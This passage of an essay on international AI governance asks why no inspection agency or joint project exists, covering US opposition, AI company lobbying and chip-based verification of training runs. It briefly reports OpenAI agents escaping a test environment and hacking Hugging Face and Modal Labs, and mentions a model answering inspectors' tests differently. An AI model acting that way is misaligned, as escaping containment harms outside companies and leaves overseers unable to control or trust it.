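If a hundred other governments founded the authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023, its inspectors would want to visit data centres in Virginia and Texas, because the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Only American law could require the owners to let them in.

American companies could volunteer for foreign inspections, as some of their leaders say they would like to, but that would carry risks. In his September post, Trump wrote that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, the Pentagon had previously designated a supply-chain risk. A company in that position might hesitate to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors against the president's wishes.

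The authority's members could also close their markets to companies that refused inspection. This would be a serious threat, because by Kratsios's own figures more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. But if the companies still refused, members would lose access to the best models, and the American government could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

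If the United States refused to pay, a new UN agency would also start with a large funding gap, since the country is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget. Other rich countries could fill the gap for an inspection agency, because inspections would cost far less than frontier AI. They would find it much harder to replace American companies in a joint frontier project. Kratsios said that the four largest planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

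Other countries could still found an organization without the United States. In 1998, 120 states voted to create the International Criminal Court, and the United States was one of seven that voted against. The court opened in 2002 and has convicted several people, but the United States has never accepted its authority over Americans and has imposed sanctions on some of its judges and prosecutors. An AI agency founded in the same way might do useful work elsewhere, but it would have little authority over the American companies that most of its founders were worried about.

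### What the dates show

Trump's opposition cannot explain why none of the four missing bodies was under construction before he returned to office in January 2025. The American government was friendly to international cooperation on AI during the roughly 20 months between OpenAI's proposal in May 2023 and his return. The UN Advisory Body decided against recommending an agency in September 2024, also before his return, partly because member states showed little interest.

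The test has limits. Twenty months is a short time to found an international organization, so a slow start would not have been surprising even with strong American support. American reluctance may also have mattered before it became open hostility. Other governments could see that the Biden administration preferred non-binding agreements and may have decided that proposing anything stronger was pointless, though there is little public evidence either way.

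Events after January 2025 count against the simplest version of the explanation, that nothing can be built if the United States objects. The scientific panel started work despite the American vote against it. The Global Dialogue met, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, and a group of European countries launched a frontier laboratory. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and WAICO's founders did not need American permission.

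But these bodies were relatively easy to found without the United States because they need so little from it. The panel can study published research, the Dialogue needs only willing participants, and WAICO depends mainly on China. A much better test would be an organization that needed American inspections, data or chips, and that other governments seriously tried to build over American objections. No government had tried this by early December 2026. If the 21 countries that signed September's statement on frontier AI negotiate a body that verifies compliance, that will be the first such attempt.

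American opposition therefore largely explains why an enforcement agency with authority over the leading companies has been out of reach since 2025, but it does little to explain why nobody had started to build one earlier. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of an emergency body, since the administration has proposed notifying China of AI incidents and could accept similar arrangements with its allies. It is weakest for the UN's fund for sharing AI's benefits, which Europe, Japan or the Gulf states could pay for without American help but have not.

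## What AI companies wanted

Another possible reason these institutions were never built is that AI companies did not want them. The companies owned the frontier models and employed many of the people who understood them, so governments could hardly build an inspection agency or a joint laboratory without the companies' help.

A company could obstruct an international body in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. First, it could openly oppose the body. That would leave letters, speeches or lobbying disclosures against a particular proposal, and perhaps a government would have changed its mind afterwards.

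An AI company could also support an agency that would start work only in the distant future. This would place no limits on the company today and would make it look responsible. The best evidence of its sincerity would be how it behaved as the danger it had described came closer. A sincere supporter would suggest a threshold that its next model might cross, let inspectors in early and give up some revenue. Repeatedly raising the threshold so that its models never reached it would suggest that the company was insincere.

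An AI company could also refuse to share its models or computing power, which would do the most harm to a joint frontier project or an organization that distributes benefits. Showing this would require evidence that the company turned down a serious request, with money and security provided, from a government or an international body.

### OpenAI between 2023 and early 2026

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee on May 16, 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and he mentioned the IAEA as a precedent for international rules. OpenAI published its proposal for an international authority on May 22. On May 24, Altman said in London that the company might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but he soon took this back. In June, Time magazine published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not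 in itself a high-risk system.

OpenAI was asking for a world authority over future models while lobbying for the EU's AI Act to put lighter rules on its existing ones. These positions were consistent because its proposal exempted existing systems. But the AI Act would soon come to a vote, while nobody had set a date for creating the authority.

In 2023 OpenAI also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. The annual limit resembles what several companies asked for in 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI mostly asked American politicians for lighter regulation. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut them down. In March 2025 it asked the White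 House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May 2025 Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman said again that the world might need something like the IAEA. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same event.

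### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2023 that the world should start with an equivalent of the IPCC and might later need equivalents of CERN and the IAEA. He repeated the CERN and IAEA ideas in early 2025. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), published on Google DeepMind's website, described four proposed bodies and warned that one of them, an AI Safety Project, might struggle to get adequate access to the best models from all the relevant developers. Google, which owns the laboratory, opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier AI.

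In May 2023, Microsoft proposed a new American agency to license the most capable models. A year later it was less interested in creating new institutions. For *Global Governance* (2024), it asked outside experts to write case studies of ICAO, CERN, the IAEA and similar bodies. Microsoft concluded that governments should focus less on which institution to copy than on which functions AI needs, such as managing global risks and setting common standards. It expected overlapping institutions to carry out these functions, and noted that formal treaties were more likely to win support at the end of the Second World War than today.

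Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, sat on the UN Advisory Body in a personal capacity, and Google's James Manyika was one of its two co-chairs. People from the industry therefore took part in the body's decision not to recommend an agency. But they were only three people out of about 40, and the lack of interest among member states would probably have led to the same decision by itself.

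Anthropic asked mainly for national rules. At a November 2024 meeting of the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that testing had to be mandatory because nothing else could ensure that companies kept their promises, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Anthropic called the Paris summit three months later a "missed opportunity". After California's SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This was not quite an endorsement, but it was more support than Anthropic's main competitors gave. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

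### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta came closest to open opposition. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in October 2023 that regulating AI research would be counterproductive, and accused companies that warned of catastrophe of wanting to keep out competitors. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta had a commercial reason for its position, because a licensing agency might have stopped it from publishing the weights of its Llama models.

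DeepSeek has the same reason to object, but its leaders rarely speak in public. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry association. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, said in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he did not propose an agency. China has no public lobbying register like the American one, so outsiders cannot tell what Chinese developers ask of their government.

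### What the lobbying money shows

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $3 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

Microsoft and Google typically report spending around $10 million a year or more on lobbying the US federal government. The reported figures cover every subject, so Meta's include privacy and children's safety as well as AI. Companies must list the bills and topics they lobby on, but not which side they took. No bill to create or join an international AI agency came close to a vote, so the records contain little about one.

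Much of the money spent on AI politics goes to elections. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that wanted a single national framework to replace differing state laws. Meta started its own groups soon afterwards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules, but these fights were about American law rather than international institutions.

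AI companies did not always get the policies they lobbied for. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, is better evidence of industry power, though prominent Democrats in Congress had also asked him to veto it. Both cases suggest that companies can help stop a binding rule when politicians are already divided over it. No proposal for an international AI agency got far enough that companies needed to stop it.

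### "Pacing the Frontier"

The companies' public positions changed in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

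A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,171 signatures at first and more than 1,300 within days. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

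The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for international work, but not for an international organization. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later made two recommendations that governments could follow without founding a new organization: that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, and that national AI institutes work together on the same problems.

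### Amodei's plans

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed a coalition of democracies in June. Its members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also use compatible safety standards, defend one another against hostile AI and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. The coalition would therefore perform some functions of a certification scheme and a benefit-distribution organization, but each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. National governments would hold the power to block dangerous models, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

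In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two things had changed his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

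- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

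Among the other leaders, Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Altman about ninety minutes later and Hassabis that evening, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that Altman also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Berkowitz saw no similar change of position in China.

Amodei's argument depends on international agreement more than the order of his steps suggests. He hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two for safety research. But he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If that lead is only months, they cannot gain a year unless China slows down too or export controls lengthen the lead. He wants to try both, but export controls give China a reason to distrust an agreement.

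In November, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies. The government would be able to block a training run or a release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. That could lengthen a six-month cycle between model generations to eight or nine months, though the delay would be shorter if older models could do much of the work during the wait. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

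By then the companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, on September 29. VandeHei and Allen describe a series of further appeals on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

| Appeal in 2026 | Main request | International part |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools for slowing automated AI development | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress | Coordination among democracies, then with authoritarian states |
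| Amodei, November | US law | Coordination with China while keeping export controls |
| OpenAI, November | Limits on superintelligence, with safeguards proved before each new threshold | Shared safety standards |
| Hassabis, November | Human control of AI | A global pact, as proposed by British prime minister Andy Burnham |

Hassabis's endorsement of a pact was the most clearly international of the November appeals, although a pact need not create an organization to enforce it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, an aim similar to that of OpenAI's 2023 proposal. But in 2026 the companies mainly asked for national law, common standards and talks between governments, rather than an international inspectorate like the one OpenAI had described in 2023.

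### Would regulation shut out competitors?

David Sacks made the opposite criticism of Amodei's September and November proposals, arguing that leading companies want an agency because it would protect them from smaller ones. His main argument is that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed cost of having it assessed, but the many small companies that build custom models cannot.

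Sacks made a more specific objection in October to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and he thought this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

The arithmetic partly supports him. One H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If mandatory testing cost $5 million per model (an invented figure), it would add more than a third to the start-up's bill but only 0.5% to the bill of a company spending $1 billion. The problem would be worse under some of the international proposals. Trager and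 colleagues, for example, suggested requiring licences from about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size would cost only about $1.4 million at the same rental price.

Legislators could deal with much of this by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size. But a threshold that rises too quickly would miss small models that have become dangerous, including ones that anyone can download and modify. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about those.

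Parts of Amodei's November plan are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted comfortable rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

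Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Unlike Sacks's criticism, which is an argument against a stronger public authority, Karpf's is an argument for one.

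If Sacks is right about their motives, leading companies wanted a licensing agency, so their preferences cannot explain why none exists. The two criticisms are compatible if the companies want national rules that they help to write, but not an international agency with foreign governments on its board. The appeals of 2026 would fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the American government had ruled out an international agency and the companies asked for what they thought they could get.

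### How the evidence fits

AI companies' open opposition to domestic and European rules is well documented, and Meta was the most consistent opponent. There is little public evidence that any of these companies lobbied against a particular international body. In late 2026 several of them asked for binding rules at home and could not get them. VandeHei and Allen point out that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The industry may still be able to block laws it dislikes, but it does not control American AI policy.

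OpenAI's conduct from 2023 to 2025 fits fairly well with supporting an agency only in the distant future. In 2023 the leaders of most advanced laboratories agreed that AI could pose an existential risk, but they did not slow down. The Future of Life Institute complained about this at the time in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*. Musk signed the institute's call for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company less than four months later. In June 2026, Amodei also argued for delaying the strictest controls. He wrote that they might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, once AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft, but that governments should not get ahead of themselves.

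By the autumn some companies were making real sacrifices. Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like another bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Admitting evaluators is the kind of voluntary first step that OpenAI had suggested in 2023. The companies can still reverse all of these decisions, which they could not do if an agency had ordered them. A company would give stronger evidence that it wanted international oversight if it lobbied for an international inspectorate against the wishes of the American government, or offered to admit inspectors from the 21 countries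 behind September's statement on frontier AI.

We mostly don't know whether companies would refuse to share their models, because no government or international body is publicly known to have offered to pay for a frontier company's models and been turned down. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before release, so they will share access for some purposes. But a joint project that built on their models would need the weights, which testing does not require. DeepSeek gives its weights away, and Meta did so with Llama, so unwillingness to share is a poor explanation in their case.

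Anthropic has argued that democracies must keep their lead in computing power and avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up, which would rule out a project like MAGIC with China as a full partner. That position still allows sharing with allies, which Amodei's coalition would depend on. In the clearest case so far, which Winter-Levy recounts, Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to partner countries shortly before the American government made it cut off foreign users in June 2026. The order came from the Commerce Department and covered the company's two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It cited national security concerns without defining them.

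## Whether compliance could be checked

Amodei's plan to coordinate with authoritarian states depends on verification, meaning technical checks or inspections to confirm that a state or company is keeping an agreement. If nobody can verify compliance for AI, that alone may explain why there is no enforcement agency, because governments had little reason to found one that could not identify violators.

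Two months before OpenAI proposed an international authority, Shavit (2023) proposed monitoring AI training through the chips it runs on, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms are much easier to hide. Most later work on verification starts from the same idea.

### What inspectors would need to know

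Checking compliance with an agreement on frontier AI could involve finding out where the chips are, whether anyone is training a model above the agreed limit, what a finished model can do, and how people are using it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared activity. For a declared training run, inspectors must confirm that the developer trained the model it describes and that the model has the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared activity, they must also account for everything else that known data centres were doing and make sure that nobody has a hidden one. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others does little good.

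Most of the research concerns the first two questions, which are about hardware. Judging what a model can do is harder between rivals, because the test itself may be secret. Asia Society describes a benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities that the American government began developing in June 2026. The benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal something about the country's own cyber operations. China would be unlikely to accept results from a test it could not see.

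Deployment is the hardest to check. Inspectors could test a company's public products, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss private uses, such as a government's disinformation campaign. A dishonest company might also recognize the inspectors' questions and have its product answer them differently. Shavit notes that once somebody has copied a model, it can run on consumer chips that no agency tracks.

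### The main methods

A chip register would give every AI chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows the chip is near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

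*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler checks, such as a video tour of a data centre in which a remote auditor tells the staff where to go. It suggests that enforcing American export controls would be a good test of methods for a later international agreement. That may be true technically, but China would have reason to distrust a system the United States first used to keep chips from it.

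Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the data centres for just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

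Inspectors can already visit data centres and count chips, and arms control offers a precedent for stationing them there permanently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Uppsala University, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspectors could recognise a missile by sight, but inspecting a data centre's machines may not show whether a company is training a harmless model or a dangerous one, because both may use identical machines and differ only in their code and data.

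Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, which cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

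Engineers could also build checks into the chips, for example a counter that records how many operations a chip has performed. H100s already have such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Engineers could instead attach separate devices that measure a chip's power use or copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would provide evidence of what a known data centre had done, but they would not help anyone find an unknown one.

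Shavit's own method is to examine training records. At random moments, a chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data and settings. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the matching record, then repeats parts of the training to see whether they give the same result. A model's numbers depend so heavily on how it was trained that a false record should be very hard to construct, although nobody has yet proved this.

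Developers would not want to hand such records to a rival government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The centre would run the comparison and report whether the training followed the rules, without showing either side the other's data.

The table gives the main weakness of each method. Its readiness ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 mechanisms.

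| Method | What it can show | Readiness | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | A few years of engineering | Use old or smuggled chips |
| Inspection | What equipment a site has | Ready now | Keep the site secret |
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centres are | Ready now | Split the work among small sites |
| Checks built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | Tamper with the chips |
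| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic and power use | Needs research | Disguise the work |
| Training records | What happened in a training run | Needs research | Forge the records |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Any kind of violation | Ready now | Involve only a few loyal people |

### How many chips to check

Suppose a treaty requires permission for training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a company secretly carries out one of 10²⁶. Each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical maximum. Each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the company needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

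If those chips are among a million registered ones and all of them keep accurate logs, 3.2% of the registered chips hold evidence of the run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 96.8% chance of missing it. The chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.968ⁿ, so a random check of 71 chips finds the run with 90% probability, and checking twice as many raises this to 99%. Shavit thought that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 71 would take one person less than a month.

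The logs do not need to be very detailed. Shavit assumed that each chip would save a copy once every ten days on average. Only copies from the second half of this run would prove a violation, because the company would still be below the limit in the first half. But a chip has about a 99% chance of saving at least one copy in those 45 days, so the result barely changes.

Lower limits would require inspectors to check many more chips. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence, the company would need only about 320 chips, so inspectors would have to check about 7,200. For a run of 10²², the level at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval, the company would need three or four chips, and inspectors would have to check roughly half of the million. That is presumably why Scher and colleagues would put chips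 in monitored facilities instead of relying on samples.

Worldwide checks would take a few hundred inspectors. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, when the IAEA had about 280 inspectors. The world now has about twice that many chips, so checking them would take perhaps 460 inspectors if the chips were as fast as he assumed.

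The calculation fails if the register is incomplete or the logs are false.

| Situation | Chance of finding the run with 71 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips are registered and their logs are honest | 90% | 71 |
| Half of the company's chips are unregistered | 68% | 143 |
| The logs are false, and inspectors notice one false log in ten | 20% | 719 |
| None of the company's chips are registered | 0% | No number is enough |

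The last case is a realistic danger. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for about 30 runs of this size at once, although their owners are probably using most of them for ordinary work. At 2025 prices, the company could buy 32,000 H100s for about $1 billion. On one site, the chips would use about 32 megawatts, and a satellite would probably spot the site unless the company tried to hide it. The company could instead divide the chips among eight sites of 4 megawatts each. Training across several sites is less efficient, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the loss will be small.

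Exemptions could have the same effect. Shavit conceded that there was no straightforward way to tell AI training from other scientific computing, so some chips would have to run without his logging system. If the treaty exempted 5% of the million chips, the company could do its entire run on exempt chips.

### How long the tools would take

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could have reliable tools for checking compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop checks built into chips, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then it may be too late to make manufacturers include the checks, because chipmaking may have spread beyond today's few companies. The paper estimates that this could happen by about 2032, or by 2036 on more optimistic assumptions.

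Harack and colleagues think that verified rules for data centres are possible within a few years of serious effort. They rely more on attached devices than on the chips themselves, and these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Older factories could make them while both sides watched, whereas nobody can fully check the inside of an advanced chip without destroying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less optimistic, estimating one to three years for secure additions to existing chips and two to five for new chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could probably get around both kinds until researchers solve several open problems. These estimates are all for systems that nobody has tested against a hostile government.

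A very strict agreement would need fewer new verification tools. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off and check that it stays off. This helps to explain why Scher and colleagues thought their treaty was already technically feasible in 2025. The more advanced tools are mainly useful for letting permitted work continue, which most governments and companies would insist on. The lack of mature tools is therefore a bigger obstacle to moderate rules than to a complete halt, although a halt would still require inspectors to find hidden chips.

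### Who decides what is good enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), neither number came from a technical expert. Both reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet states did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

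Better verification methods were therefore not enough to produce an agreement on nuclear tests, and Daley argues that they could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who check a training run might also learn how quickly a rival can gather computing power and which sites do secret work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley recommends testing in advance what each method would reveal, though he accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

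His example is an agreement that would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. That would be easier to accept than a limit, but it would raise the same problem of secrecy. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would also have little reason to give its rival any warning.

### Which missing bodies needed these tools

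Harack and colleagues rated whether governments could verify various kinds of agreement in 2025, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort. Their categories roughly match the proposed institutions that were never built.

| Agreement | Closest missing body | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for computing in data centres | Enforcement agency, or a project with a monopoly | No | Yes |
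| Detecting AI emergencies from computing activity and responding | Part of an emergency body | No | Maybe |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Joint project without a monopoly | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge | Benefit distribution | Yes, if the provider accepts the risk of misuse | The same |

Methods for verifying compliance were immature, which is a good explanation for why no agency was created that could license frontier training in both the United States and China. The same explanation applies equally to MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, because its members would have had to show that nobody was secretly training a large model elsewhere.

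The difficulty of checking compliance is a weaker explanation for why jurisdictional certification was never built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that a country can begin regulating its own developers with methods that are available or nearly so, such as cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on their customers. The certifying organization would still have to judge whether each regulator was honest, but a few allies that trusted one another could have started without new hardware.

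The difficulty of verification does little to explain why no open research centre like the one LAION proposed was built, since its members could have seen how it spent their money. It also does little to explain the lack of a system for emergency notification. A government can warn others about an incident without letting them inspect its data centres, and the warning is useful even if they doubt the details. Governments could give these warnings over a telephone line without new tools, though detecting emergencies automatically would require them.

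Most ways of distributing AI's benefits do not need verification. It would matter if an organization gave away large numbers of chips on condition that nobody used them for weapons, but the UN's proposed fund has no money to buy chips.

### Must the methods come first?

The IAEA began without working methods of verification. In 1957 and for several years afterwards, it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to Fischer, its director of external relations at the time. Its first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small Norwegian reactor, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Once the IAEA had a verification system, the United States began to hand over the job of checking the nuclear material it had supplied to other countries.

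An AI agency could start the same way, with a few inspectors and a research budget. But the IAEA had time to learn because competitive nuclear power was far away and other arrangements already covered some of the trade in nuclear material. The United States had its own safeguards agreements with its customers, and the European nuclear organization Euratom developed a system while the IAEA was still working on one. AI companies are already training powerful models, so governments would expect an AI agency to be useful much sooner.

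For the nuclear test ban, work on verification began before states had agreed on a treaty. A Group of Scientific Experts from different countries worked on detection methods for twenty years from 1976, and states later used its ideas in the verification system of the 1996 treaty. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the contribution of NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute whose director was the group's scientific secretary throughout. The group's work shows that experts from rival countries can develop methods before their governments agree on a treaty, but AI governance probably cannot wait twenty years.

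There is good evidence that lack of money has held back verification methods for AI. Baker and colleagues put funding for the field at about $4.1 million in 2024, which is less than 0.5% of what the chips in the example would cost, and expected between $2 million and $10 million in 2025. In early 2025 they found little or no work under way on the technical problems they considered most important. The Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. The blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls it the first of its kind.

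It seems likely that governments created neither an agency nor methods for checking compliance because they did not want a binding agreement enough to prepare for one. An agency with a budget would probably have developed the methods faster, but governments willing to pay for an agency could also have paid for the research without one. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will, however promising the technology.

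The history of the nuclear test ban suggests that if verification were the main obstacle, governments would negotiate seriously and then disagree about how many inspections to allow or how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect. No two governments are publicly known to have reached that stage over frontier AI.

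## The lack of a triggering crisis

Governments may never have begun serious negotiations because nothing had frightened them into it. On this view, states create strong institutions mainly after a disaster or a near miss. AI had caused no disaster by 2023, when scholars and companies proposed these bodies. By late 2026 it had caused several alarming incidents, which allow a limited test of the explanation.

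### Focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws the government's attention to a problem. He thought policy could change when three things came together: attention to a problem (which is mostly what a disaster provides), a solution somebody had already worked out, and favourable politics.

Thomas Birkland later gave the idea a stricter definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, it affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

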